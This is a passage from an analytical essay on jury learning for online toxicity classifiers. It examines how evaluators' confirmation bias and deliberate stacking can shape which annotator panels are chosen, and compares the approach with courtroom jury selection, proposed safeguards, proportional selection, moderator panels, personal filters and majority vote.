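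A moderator can follow his own rule for a panel's makeup and still let confirmation bias decide who sits on it. Suppose his rule requires five women, and the first panel he tries, which happens to be mostly older jurors, labels the forum's running joke toxic. He swaps them for younger jurors, which his rule allows because it doesn't mention age, and keeps the new panel because the joke now passes. The new panel still has five women, so nobody can tell from the list of jurors that he kept it for its verdict on the joke.

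Confirmation bias could cause all three problems, but carelessness or poor data could explain a miscount or a wrong membership figure just as well. Keeping a panel because of its verdict is the clearest case of the bias and the hardest to detect. The founder may have a good reason to change a panel after seeing its verdict, which might show that no juror understands the forum's slang. But the choice is biased if he looks for such problems only in panels that disagree with him.

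### Finding the differences one expects

Gordon and colleagues explain jury learning through an imagined user, Saanvi, who runs a news-sharing site. She has trained an ordinary classifier to detect personal attacks, but she and many members often disagree with its decisions. She switches to jury learning and explores different panels to confirm the group differences she expects. She finds that men are more likely to rate borderline comments as non-toxic, and notes that many of her users are women. She also finds that older jurors rate more comments as toxic than younger jurors do. She then builds a panel that she believes better represents her community's members and values.

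The researchers present this as good use of the system, and much of it is, because comparing men with women could have proved Saanvi wrong. But a result that fits her expectation supports it only to the extent that the result would be unlikely if she were wrong. Nickerson measures this by dividing the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true by its chance if the hypothesis is false. He cites several studies in which people attended to the first number and ignored the second.

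Suppose Saanvi opens a panel of six men and six women and sees that the women rate a comment higher on average. If women really rate such comments 0.3 points higher, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7, she would see this 77% of the time. If there were no difference, she would still see it 50% of the time. If she starts out considering these two possibilities equally likely, one such comment raises the probability of a real difference to 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.50), or 61%. If the women's average is higher on three different comments in a row, the probability rises to 79%. Three such comments are decent evidence, but she could easily stop after the first, which is barely any evidence.

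Looking at more comments can't correct an error in the model, because every vote Saanvi sees is a prediction. If the model makes women look more alike than they are, she will keep confirming a stereotype that the model learned during training. To check the stereotype, she would have to look at ratings from real women.

Her choice of test comments matters too. Nickerson describes an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which participants tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested it with more successive even numbers. Every test got a yes, but it would also have got a yes if the rule had been any three increasing numbers. To tell the two rules apart, participants had to try a sequence that broke the rule they had guessed.

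An evaluator can make the same mistake with a panel meant to catch misogyny. She enters ten misogynistic comments, the panel labels all ten toxic, and she is satisfied. A panel that labelled everything toxic would have passed the same test. She would notice the problem only if she also tried comments she considers harmless, such as friends swearing at each other.

Her list of test comments wouldn't prove that she was biased, though. Wetherick, a critic of Wason's experiment, pointed out that someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may be testing "numbers that go up by two" or ruling out "even numbers", and the experimenter can't tell which. An evaluator who enters a misogynistic comment may likewise be hoping for agreement or looking for a failure.

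Other evaluators choose groups by how they think those groups will vote, without testing their expectations, as three of Gordon's moderators did. An evaluator who adds Black jurors to get more votes that a post about Black people is harmful might get fewer, because Black annotators in *ModelCitizens* often saw less harm in such posts than outsiders did. A mistaken stereotype can therefore keep an evaluator from getting the verdict they want, but only until they see the predicted votes.

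### Stopping at a welcome verdict

An evaluator who dislikes a panel's verdict can try another panel and stop once they get a verdict they like. Even if every panel is reasonable, doing this moves the final labels towards the evaluator's own opinions.

The size of the effect depends on how different the panels are. The moderators' panels reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's labels. If each of five new panels had a 14% chance of reversing a given label, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. This is a simplification, because it assumes that every comment is equally likely to have its label reversed and that the panels' decisions are independent.

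The verdicts of real panels are correlated because the panels draw on the same annotators and the same model, and because a comment that nearly everyone finds harmless will be labeled non-toxic whoever sits on the panel. The table shows the chance that at least one panel reverses the label of a randomly chosen comment. In every row, a single panel reverses 14% of labels, but the rows differ in how those reversals are spread across comments.

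| How likely each panel is to flip a label | 1 panel | 2 panels | 5 panels | 10 panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% for every comment | 14% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 50% for 28% of comments, zero for the rest | 14% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| 70% for 20% of comments, zero for the rest | 14% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% for 14% of comments, zero for the rest | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Gordon's team found more flips among the comments that annotators disagreed on most, so the figure in the top row is too high. They didn't report how often different moderators' panels flipped the same comments, so we can't tell from their results which of the other rows is closest.

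Correlation makes it unlikely that trying several panels will reverse the label on most comments, but it doesn't prevent this on contested ones. In the third row, an evaluator who tries five panels on a contested comment has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that reverses the label. Evaluators are also most likely to have strong opinions about these comments.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator tries panels without knowing how each group votes, as the moderators did. An evaluator who can see the votes will shift seats toward groups that favor the result they want. The counterfactual panel shows a composition that reverses the label, if one exists, without any trial and error.

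Saanvi's scenario has a similar problem on a larger scale, because she judges the system partly by whether she agrees with it. After she tests her panel privately, its decisions make much more sense to her and her community members. Suppose she tests five panels on 20 comments each, and every panel would agree with her on 75% of all comments. If the scores vary independently, the best of the five will agree with her on about 86% of its test comments on average. She will think she has found a better panel, although all five are equally good by her own standard. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best panel will still appear to agree with her on about 80%.

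Other members' agreement is better evidence than Saanvi's own, unless most of them already share her views. Gordon and colleagues then have her bring in community stakeholders, who test different panels and agree on one. A verdict that pleases Saanvi may annoy another stakeholder, so the group is less likely to stop searching at her favourite panel. Next, they test the system privately for longer and initially use it only to prioritise comments for human moderators, which limits the harm from a poor panel.

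However, the consultation comes after Saanvi has built a panel she likes, and Nickerson reports that once people have taken a position, they tend to defend it, even if they weighed the evidence fairly beforehand. It is also unclear from the scenario who chooses the stakeholders. If Saanvi invites the members who complained about the old classifier in the same terms she did, the group may share her expectations.

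### Rigging a panel on purpose

Gordon and colleagues concede that an evaluator could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that a panel of racist jurors would produce a racist model. Anyone who sees a panel's composition will notice that a whole group has been left out, so this is a poor way to rig it.

Choosing individuals, which the system allows, is more effective. Suppose women's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the evaluator fills six seats with women from the strictest tenth. If the ratings follow a bell curve, those six rate the comment about 1.2 points higher than the average woman, which raises the panel's score by about 0.6. Moving six seats between groups that differ by 0.3 points raises it by only 0.15. The evaluator could still truthfully describe the panel as six women and six men.

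The advantage would be smaller over many comments, since someone who is strict about slurs may not mind swearing. The display would also offer a clue, because the verdicts would vary less with the same six women on all 100 panels than with women drawn at random by the system.

Evidence from courts also suggests that knowing individual jurors matters more than knowing their groups. *Power to Bias?* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) studied what happens when American courts give lawyers more power in jury selection, and found that skilled lawyers can use it to stack juries, apparently more by learning about particular jurors than by relying on race. Lawyers have to learn about jurors by questioning them in court, while an evaluator can read each juror's past ratings on the screen.

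### What people choose to read

No experiment seems to have directly tested confirmation bias in jury learning. The moderators in Gordon's study saw no verdicts, so they couldn't have stopped changing their panels once they got a verdict they liked. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people choose what to read and how lawyers choose jurors.

Psychologists call the preference for reading that matches one's views selective exposure, or congeniality bias. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, explain that this is the part of confirmation bias that affects which information people select, before they interpret it. Early experiments had such inconsistent results that one review found no general tendency to avoid opposing information. More recent studies have consistently found that people tend to prefer messages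 that match their attitudes.

In two experiments, with 548 and 1,023 participants, Wimmer's team asked people about their attitudes towards refugees. Each participant then chose one of three texts about migration: a short story, a journalistic report told as a story, or a factual article. All three were favourable to migrants, so nobody could avoid that view by choosing a different text. Across both experiments, people with more negative attitudes leaned towards the factual article, though the second experiment alone showed no clear effect. The experiments tested which format people choose for unwelcome information, not how strongly they avoid it. If the result carries over to panels, evaluators might accept a plain count of opposing votes more readily than the profile of a juror who disagrees with them.

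Another design tests whether people will accept a smaller prize to avoid opposing views. In *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time*, participants said whether Spain should do more to help refugees from North Africa. They then chose between reading and answering questions about eight arguments against their view, for a chance to win 10 euros, or eight arguments for it, for a chance to win 7. An experiment on jury learning could similarly pay evaluators slightly more to inspect panels that disagree with them.

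Confirmation bias also depends on people's motives. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, a German study of mental health information, cites a meta-analysis that identified two. People who want to defend their opinion choose information that supports it, while people who want an accurate answer may look at information that contradicts it. Moderators probably have both motives, since they want their forum to work and have years of past decisions to defend.

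These experiments make it likely that some evaluators will prefer panels that agree with them, but they don't show how many will or how strongly. Someone who reads an article they agree with can still change their mind later. Choosing a panel is much closer to what lawyers do when they choose a jury, because the panelists' predicted opinions become decisions about other users' comments.

### What lawyers manage to predict

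Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question potential jurors (voir dire). Each side can then remove a limited number without giving a reason (peremptory challenges). Lawyers openly want jurors who favour their side, so their record is evidence of how well a determined partisan can choose, but not of whether someone trying to be fair unintentionally favours people who agree with them.

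In *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, Zeisel and Diamond (1978) checked lawyers' choices of jurors in 12 federal criminal trials in Illinois. They asked the jurors whom the lawyers had removed to stay in the courtroom, watch the trial and vote at the end, and 85 took part. The researchers combined these votes with those of the real jurors to estimate how the original jury would have voted if neither side had removed anyone.

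They scored each lawyer from −100 for the worst possible use of challenges to +100 for the best, with 0 for leaving the balance of opinion unchanged. Prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defence lawyers +17.0, but individual scores varied widely, from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defence lawyers.

In seven of the 12 trials, the challenges made little difference to the likely verdict. In the most extreme case, a politician's trial for extortion and tax evasion, they reduced the estimated chance of conviction from 84% to 12%. The prosecutor in that trial scored −61 and the defence lawyer +19. Twelve trials are too few for a reliable average, and the researchers had to estimate some votes, but it is plausible that lawyers often choose badly and that their choices occasionally matter a great deal.

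Professional jury consultants do somewhat better. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) recruited 410 mock jurors, who answered a questionnaire, read about a wrongful dismissal case and gave a verdict. Three consultants used the questionnaires to predict which side each juror would favour. The researchers trained two simple programs on 273 of the jurors, then compared the programs' and consultants' predictions for the other 137.

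| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "plaintiff" | about 57% |
| Majority vote of the three consultants | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the verdicts of similar jurors | 79.6% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 81.8% |

The top row isn't in the paper but follows from its figures for the consultants' errors. Compared with always guessing "plaintiff", the consultants were about 12 percentage points more accurate and the better program about 25 points more accurate. Leaving out jurors who favoured neither side probably made the task easier for everyone.

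Adding traits such as race and gender to the data on jurors' opinions didn't change either program's accuracy. The researchers counted one opinion, on whether employers should consider race in hiring, as a demographic trait, so the two categories weren't entirely separate. Still, the result matches the toxicity studies in which people's opinions and past ratings predicted their judgements better than their demographic traits did. An evaluator who relies on demographic stereotypes to predict votes would probably do no better than the consultants, who at least knew the jurors' opinions.

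That is only mildly reassuring, because poor human judgement limits biased selection in court, and jury learning removes much of that limit. Evaluators don't have to predict votes themselves, because the system shows them how each juror is likely to vote on the comment in question before they settle on a panel. A lawyer with that information would be very unlikely to score −61.

*Hypothesis Testing in Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (Crocker Otis, Greathouse and colleagues, 2014) reports the research closest to confirmation bias itself. In two studies, lawyers and law students tested an idea about a potential juror's attitudes. Craig's student thesis, *Whose Decision Is It, Anyway?* (2019), describes the design in more detail. In one study, participants read a profile of an imaginary juror and wrote two questions to find out whether that person supported the death penalty, or opposed it. In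 the other, they tested whether the juror was authoritarian, libertarian or either. They then drew conclusions from hypothetical answers.

The researchers used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate what the participants should have concluded. The participants' conclusions depended too much on which questions they had asked, and in some cases on which idea the researchers had told them to test. They also read too much into the answers. According to Craig, the lawyers in the second study mostly asked questions where a "yes" would confirm the idea, and participants ignored how common each attitude was.

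An evaluator who reads a few past ratings in a juror's profile could easily make the same mistakes. After two lenient ratings, she might decide that the juror tolerates abuse, although lenient ratings are common and the comments may have been mild. But Crocker Otis and colleagues gave their participants a hypothesis to test, whereas an evaluator brings her own. That could make the bias stronger if she cares about being right, or weaker if she knows the community well and starts with a better hypothesis.

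In court, each side's preferences about jurors can also be offset by the other side's, but an evaluator who chooses a jury learning panel alone has no such check. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) analysed 277 civil trials and found that each side's challenges were related to jurors' race or ethnicity, but in opposite directions, so together they had no overall effect on the make-up of the juries.

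Biased panel selection matters mainly for disputed comments, just as biased jury selection matters mainly for close trials. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* used data from felony trials in four state courts and found that juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts, while juries with more religious members or higher average incomes acquitted on fewer counts. The strength of the evidence had a larger effect than these differences in composition. Moderation looks similar, since most labels in Gordon's study stayed the same whichever method produced them.

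### Can other people check an open choice?

Gordon and colleagues reply that somebody's judgements always decide the label, and that jury learning at least makes the choice of whose judgements to use explicit. They imagine an activist whose posts a classifier has removed and who wonders whether the annotators had different politics. With an ordinary classifier, the activist usually can't find out. The researchers suggest that an organisation should publish its panel and let the public try other panels in the same interface.

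Openness helps with some faults more than others. If the gaming forum's founder publishes his panel and his rule, anyone can see that he has seated two women instead of five. Members who know the forum can also challenge his estimate of how many women use it. But the published panel won't reveal that he rejected an earlier one because of a joke. He may not realize that the joke was the reason, since people with confirmation bias generally believe they have been fair. If asked for his reasons, he might give a sincere but wrong answer.

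The researchers compare public objections to a Batson challenge, named after *Batson v. Kentucky*, the 1986 case in which the US Supreme Court banned peremptory challenges based on race. The comparison fits the right to object but not the grounds for objecting, because Batson forbids lawyers to remove jurors because of their race, while jury learning lets evaluators choose them by race. Critics would need another test of which reasons are acceptable, and the obvious candidate is the evaluator's own published rule. A lawyer can also see whom the other side removes, but in jury learning nobody is removed, and critics never see the annotators who might have filled a seat.

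The difference between open and hidden choices is also smaller than the reply suggests. Gordon's own team calculated the implicit panel for the Kumar dataset, so outsiders can inspect an implicit panel when a developer records and publishes the annotators' traits. An implicit panel can be badly unrepresentative, but nobody picked its members after seeing how they would vote on a particular comment.

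Developers of ordinary classifiers can also steer the results. They choose the dataset, the rule for merging ratings and the threshold, and can keep adjusting all three until the labels look right to them. Fleisig and colleagues' objection therefore applies to these developers too. Jury learning makes such adjustment quicker, because the evaluator can change a panel and see the new verdict without retraining anything, but it also gives other people a specific panel composition to question.

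The public interface would be more useful than the published panel for detecting hidden preferences. Critics of the gaming forum could draw up twenty other panels of five women and seven men, vary the jurors' ages and politics, and see how each panel labels the running joke. If eighteen of them call it toxic and the founder's panel doesn't, he would need to explain the difference, whether or not he meant to pick a favorable panel.

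## What does human choice of the panel gain and cost?

The main practical gain from letting people choose a panel is that one set of ratings can serve many communities. An LGBTQ+ support forum that disliked an off-the-shelf classifier could recruit its own annotators and train a new one, but Kumar's dataset took more than half a million ratings, which few volunteer-run forums could afford. With jury learning, the forum can choose a different panel and keep the same ratings and model. Trying a few panels would also show developers who borrow a dataset when people they care about disagree with its labels, which Gordon and colleagues say these developers often don't know.

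The borrowed jurors may not suit the forum, though. Kumar's annotators all lived in the United States, so a cricket forum in Mumbai that asked for Asian jurors would get Asian Americans. Their ratings also date from 2021 or earlier. An evaluator who changes the panel still can't update the jurors' opinions, and none of them has rated an insult coined since.

Human choice also lets moderators use their local knowledge, but only as far as the juror sheets can express it. For example, a moderator may know that her forum's regulars swear at each other affectionately, but she can't specify a seat for someone who is used to that. She has to guess which demographic group minds swearing least, or read individual annotators' past ratings until she finds some who don't mind it.

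### Time, consistency and extra labelling

Choosing a panel is quick. The moderators in Gordon's study did it as part of a short survey. Maintaining the panel takes longer, because topic rules go out of date, members come and go, and users who object to a decision will want to know why that twelve-seat panel made it. Many moderators are volunteers. One Reddit moderator interviewed for *Venire*, who has a full-time job and a child, doubted that building consensus is always worth the effort.

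Different evaluators will also produce different labels. Two of the panels in Gordon's study would typically disagree on at least 4% or 5% of comments. This is harmless when the panels belong to forums with different tastes, but annoying when a platform replaces its evaluator and starts removing jokes it allowed the week before. Human moderators are inconsistent too. *Venire* cites two studies of large Reddit forums in which moderators who reviewed the same comments disagreed 13% and 23% of the time. A fixed panel at least treats identical comments almost identically, so most of the inconsistency arises when someone changes the panel.

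Small groups bear a burden that evaluators may not notice. The moderators gave non-binary jurors far more seats than the implicit panel does, so the verdicts would depend heavily on roughly 170 annotators. Predicting their judgments better requires them to rate more comments, and the most useful ones would be comments that attack non-binary people. Because non-binary people make up 1% of annotators, finding another 170 through ordinary recruitment would mean recruiting another 17,000 people, so a platform would probably seek out non-binary annotators or ask the existing ones to do more.

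In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues warn that such requests can unduly burden minority groups, especially if the resulting system serves them no better. They suggest using methods that need less data and letting communities control data about themselves. They also doubt that institutions will make the effort, because researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly and working closely with a community is slow.

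### What a juror's profile gives away

Kumar's dataset contains no names, but most of the complete profiles are unique to one annotator. Someone who knows that a colleague took part, and knows her age, race, education and whether she has children, might be able to identify her entry. They could then see her sexual orientation, her politics and how she rated each comment.

Gordon and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on two precautions. One is to warn annotators, before they answer, that others may be able to work out their traits. The other is differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise so that the output reveals very little about any one person.

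An evaluator can fill panel seats only by traits the dataset records, so letting panels represent more groups means storing more private information about annotators. Dataset builders could ask fewer personal questions, since past ratings and survey answers often predict toxicity judgements without demographics, but evaluators would then have fewer traits to choose by.

### Who answers for the verdict?

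A platform may tell a user that "a jury" found their deleted comment toxic, which suggests that twelve people considered it, although nobody did. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could use the jury to avoid taking a position and to deflect blame for unpopular decisions. They insist that the organisation deploying a classifier remains responsible for what it does.

Jury learning leaves the organisation using it to decide who may choose a panel, which comments go to one, when a comment needs a new panel, and how much weight a verdict has relative to a moderator's opinion. These decisions can matter as much as the panel's composition. So can the threshold, since lowering it can change a label while the published panel stays the same. To be accountable, a platform would have to publish the threshold and the rules for using verdicts along with the panel's composition.

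### Do people accept a jury's decisions?

Gordon and colleagues expected jury learning to make moderation seem more legitimate to users, partly because earlier research had found this effect with juries of real platform members. They also surveyed moderators and ordinary users about whether they would accept the authority of jury learning compared with a standard classifier, and they report the results in the paper's supplementary materials. Two experiments with panels of real people had less encouraging results than the earlier research.

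In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users four real posts on divisive subjects, each with an invented decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25.

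The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury, which the researchers had predicted would do best, and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. No other difference was statistically significant. Agreement with the decision mattered far more, accounting for a range of about 7.4 points. One step up the five-point agreement scale made slightly more difference than replacing the jury with experts. A platform that changes its panel will therefore please the people who like the new verdicts and probably won't persuade many others.

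When giving their reasons, about 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views and 26% worried that nobody would vet the jurors properly, but 42% preferred groups to a single moderator in some way. Half chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, yet about a third trusted it least.

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in 2023 with 3,000 US respondents matched to the national population. Each respondent rated 20 imaginary decision-makers who judged whether posts were "harmfully misleading". The researchers varied who the decision-makers were, how many there were, whether they had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the posts. Respondents were told to suppose they disagreed with a decision, because legitimacy matters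 most when people dislike the outcome.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of them are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| Three subject experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
| 30 representative laypeople, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three subject experts, no discussion | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced laypeople, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
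| Three politically balanced laypeople, no test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Three users of the platform, no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Lay panels could therefore match experts, but only under the most favourable conditions. Enlarging a panel from three people to 30 helped, but enlarging it further to 3,000 added nothing. Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, Democrats did the reverse, and independents rated them about the same.

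These results are hard to apply to jury learning, because a predicted panel is partly a jury and partly an algorithm. If the public saw it as an algorithm, it would start out barely ahead of a coin flip. Some of the features that helped lay panels would be easy to copy. An evaluator can balance a panel by politics, and a dataset could record who had passed a knowledge test. But simulated jurors can't discuss anything, and a panel whose makeup someone has chosen is no longer a random sample of the public. Neither experiment tested a panel chosen by race or gender, so neither shows how people would react to the most distinctive feature of jury learning.

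### Which safeguards have any evidence?

Several safeguards could limit an evaluator's influence. What evidence there is for them comes mostly from outside jury learning.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the panel | Leaving out a group unnoticed | Proposal only |
| Letting the public try other panels | Tuning a panel to favour one side | Proposal only |
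| A right to challenge exclusions | Excluding a group unfairly | The Batson rule in US courts |
| Fixing the panel before seeing verdicts | Stopping at a welcome verdict | The moderators' survey, which had no comparison group |
| Several choosers | One person's preferences | Opposing lawyers in US courts |
| Random draws | Any chooser's preferences | Ratings of representative lay panels |
| Proportional seats for opposing sides | Control by one side | A mathematical proof |

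The first two come from Gordon and colleagues, but the second conflicts with annotators' privacy. Their interface displays each juror's background and past ratings, so opening it to everyone would expose annotators' information. Hiding the profiles is only a partial fix, because visitors could still learn about individual jurors by swapping them. Suppose a public version shows only a panel's mean, and a visitor replaces one juror in twelve. If the mean rises from 0.97 to 1.12, the new juror's predicted rating must be 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 points higher than the old one's. A public version would have to stop visitors from choosing individuals, but then they couldn't check whether the evaluator had handpicked unusually strict women. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality could do that check.

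A Batson-style challenge needs someone to rule on it. In court, a lawyer who suspects the other side of removing a juror because of race must show some grounds. The other side then offers a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Jury learning has no judge, and a platform that ruled on objections to its own panels would be judging its own choices.

Fixing the panel before seeing any verdicts would prevent an evaluator from picking a panel because it gives the result she wants, but it would also prevent her from learning how the groups vote. A compromise is to divide the test comments into two sets of a hundred. She tries as many panels as she likes on the first set, commits to one, and only then sees its verdicts on the second. The panel that looks best on the first set may have scored well partly by luck, but the second set will show how good it is. If she changes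 the panel because of those verdicts, she needs a third set to test the new one.

Averaging scores from panels chosen by different evaluators reduces the effect of each evaluator's preferences. If one evaluator stacks a panel and raises its score by 0.6 points, averaging that score with those of seven honestly chosen panels reduces the rise to 0.6 / 8, or 0.075 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of preferences that all eight share, so it matters who invites the evaluators.

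Drawing panels at random from a forum's members removes the human chooser, but also the chance to give more weight to the people a comment targets. If a group makes up 5% of the members, a random panel of twelve has no one from that group 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Drawing 100 panels reduces the effect of chance, but the group still has only about 5% of the influence. The result is much like the implicit panel, though it would at least reflect the forum's members instead of Mechanical Turk workers.

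### Dividing the seats between opponents

Proportional selection lets both sides choose jurors while limiting how many seats either can take. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) develops the idea for courtrooms. Suppose two sides must choose 10 jurors from a pool of 70 "blue" and 30 "red" people, and one side prefers blue jurors while the other prefers red. Fair shares would be seven blue jurors and three red. If the sides can only remove people, with 45 strikes each, the blue side can eliminate every red. If they can only pick people, with five picks each, the red side can seat five reds.

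Takatsuji proved that mixing strikes and picks in a suitable order guarantees both sides their share. One order that meets his condition has five rounds, in each of which both sides strike nine people and then pick one. The blue side does the most damage by striking reds:

| Round | Reds at the start | After the blue side's strikes | After the red side's pick | Reds seated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
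| 1 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The red side has seated three people before the reds run out, and the other seven seats go to blues.

For a moderation panel, the two sides might be members who want stricter rules and members who want looser ones. They could see the predicted votes, so they would pick jurors by strictness instead of colour. The guarantee extends to such graded preferences. For a single comment rated from 0 to 4, it would keep a twelve-seat panel's average within a third of a point (4/12) of the whole pool's average. Proportional selection would therefore act much like a random draw, but with less random variation.

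The fairness of letting two sides choose the jury also depends on the annotator pool. If the pool had the racial mix of Kumar's annotators, a side that wanted white jurors could insist on at least eight of the twelve. The forum would first need a pool that resembled its members.

Takatsuji also found that the method can fail. When a neutral party applies each side's ranking of the jurors, a side can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. With three or more sides, mixing strikes and picks can't always guarantee every side a fair share, and with six or more, no method can always do so. Forum disputes may well have more than two sides, such as when a comment sets gay people against religious immigrants and other members just want less moderation.

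### Sending the hard cases to real moderators

*Venire*, the system that sends divisive comments to several moderators, learns from a forum's past decisions, so it picks up local norms without anyone having to translate them into demographic traits. One participant described its model as a distilled version of past moderation.

The researchers used simulations to estimate the extra work. One person judged each comment, and comments sent to a panel got a second opinion, plus a third if the first two differed. On Kumar's data, decisions were about as consistent when just over 30% of comments went to panels as when all of them did. That adds 0.3 to 0.6 readings per comment, instead of one to two. In a more realistic test, with a forum's actual rule against rudeness, a smaller training set and paid annotators in place of moderators, about 60% of comments had to go to panels.

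Sending panels the comments most likely to divide people was a poor way to improve consistency. When opinion is almost evenly split, two more votes are nearly as likely to go to the minority side as to the majority. It worked better to call a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. In the trial with six moderators, most said they would call a panel in that case, and they also called panels when they were unsure.

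"Consistent" here means matching the majority of raters. If the only Black moderator on a team sees an insult that the others miss, the system may send her decision to a panel because it is unusual, and two colleagues can outvote her. *Venire* helps a team apply its shared view more evenly, but it does little for a group that the team overlooks. The researchers also say that voting could replace discussion, or that moderators could defer to the model without realising it.

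### Letting each user decide

A platform could let each user filter what they see instead of choosing one panel for everyone. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called PRISM. It stores each user's tolerance levels on ten scales, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation, and adjusts them when the user flags a comment or lets one pass. Several copies of a language model, each with a different instruction, then judge whether that user would find a new comment hateful.

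The researchers tested PRISM with the ratings of 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. A single shared filter reached a macro F1 of 0.62, a simpler personal filter 0.75 and PRISM 0.82. The improvement may be smaller than these scores suggest, because the test may have included ratings already used to build the profiles. The 1,702 test ratings average 17 per annotator, about as many as each annotator had supplied in total. In a separate test on ratings held back from the profiles, personal filters still did better than the shared filter after only two ratings from the user.

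PRISM also hides too much. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that annotators considered hateful, but wrongly hid 311 of the other 950, about a third. The researchers defend this as the safer kind of mistake, but many users of a debating forum would disagree.

With a personal filter, an evaluator's confirmation bias affects only what that evaluator sees. But a filter can't protect people from what others read about them. If a user hides a post that spreads a lie about her, her neighbours can still see it. Gajewska and colleagues also warn that personal filters can shift the work of staying safe onto the people under attack. They propose that platforms keep enforcing basic rules against severe abuse and let users subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society organisations they trust. Both proposals are sensible, though both again involve some people deciding for others.

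### Has any platform used a predicted panel?

Yu (2025) interviewed 15 users who serve as jurors on Douyin and Sina Weibo, two large Chinese platforms where jurors vote on moderation cases without seeing each other's votes. A sense of civic duty motivated them, but they could also come to treat the work as entertainment, or as a small chore done in the hope of a later reward. Yu argues that the juries' democratic legitimacy is limited because jurors don't discuss the cases. A predicted panel would spare people this work, but it also lacks discussion.

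Predicted panels seem to have been used only in research. Gordon and colleagues tested theirs on stored comments and an imaginary platform, and Xu and colleagues retrained the model only to compare it with their own. Neither team reports that a platform has adopted it. A company could be using one privately, since platforms don't always say how they build their classifiers.

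## How do chosen panels compare with majority vote?

Suppose ten people rate a comment that mocks a minority group. Of the eight raters outside the group, six give it 0 and two give it 1. The two raters who belong to the group both give it 3. A rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Four of the ten raters call the comment toxic, so majority vote labels it non-toxic. The mean rating, 0.8, gives the same label. Yet both raters from the group the comment mocks find it clearly toxic.

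An evaluator who chooses a panel can get either label. Assume the dataset contains many more people like these, so that members of the group always give a 3, a quarter of outsiders give a 1 and the rest give a 0. If the group has *k* of the twelve seats, the panel's mean is on average

(3*k* + 0.25(12 − *k*)) / 12

| Seats for the group | Mean | Label by mean | Average votes for "toxic" | Label by head count |
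|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | non-toxic | 4.5 of 12 | non-toxic |
| 3 | 0.94 | non-toxic | 5.25 of 12 | non-toxic |
| 4 | 1.17 | toxic | 6 of 12 | tie |
| 5 | 1.40 | toxic | 6.75 of 12 | toxic |

Two raters in ten correspond to 2.4 seats in twelve, so a panel that mirrors the raters keeps the non-toxic label. The evaluator has to give the group four seats to change the label. If the platform raised the threshold to 2, the group would need eight seats.

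The label also depends on how the panel combines its members' opinions. If the group has four seats, averaging the same opinions produces a toxic label, while counting votes produces a tie. Jury learning uses the average for ratings on a scale and the vote count for yes-or-no answers.

The 100 simulated panels would show how much each label depends on who is drawn. With four seats, the members' ratings alone add up to 12, so every possible panel has a mean of at least 1. With three seats, about 40% of panels would still label the comment toxic, because some include three or more of the outsiders who gave it a 1.

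Majority vote protects the person who wrote a comment that six in ten raters consider harmless, while the four-seat panel protects the people the comment mocks. Gordon and colleagues compare their aim with that of a two-chamber legislature, which keeps a majority from always getting its way. But requiring two chambers to agree also makes it harder to act, so this comment would stay up if a platform removed comments only when both groups agreed.

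### Where majority vote is hard to beat

Majority vote works best when a question has a right answer, such as whether a comment contains a phone number. The reason is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a paper on classifying speakers at council meetings, uses to justify combining classifiers. If an odd number *M* of voters decide independently, and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

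*P* = Σ C(*M*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*M* + 1)/2 to *M*

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *M*. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, and adding more raters brings the figure closer to 100%. The raters needn't be equally good. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that large groups of independent voters still become reliable if their average accuracy is above one half.

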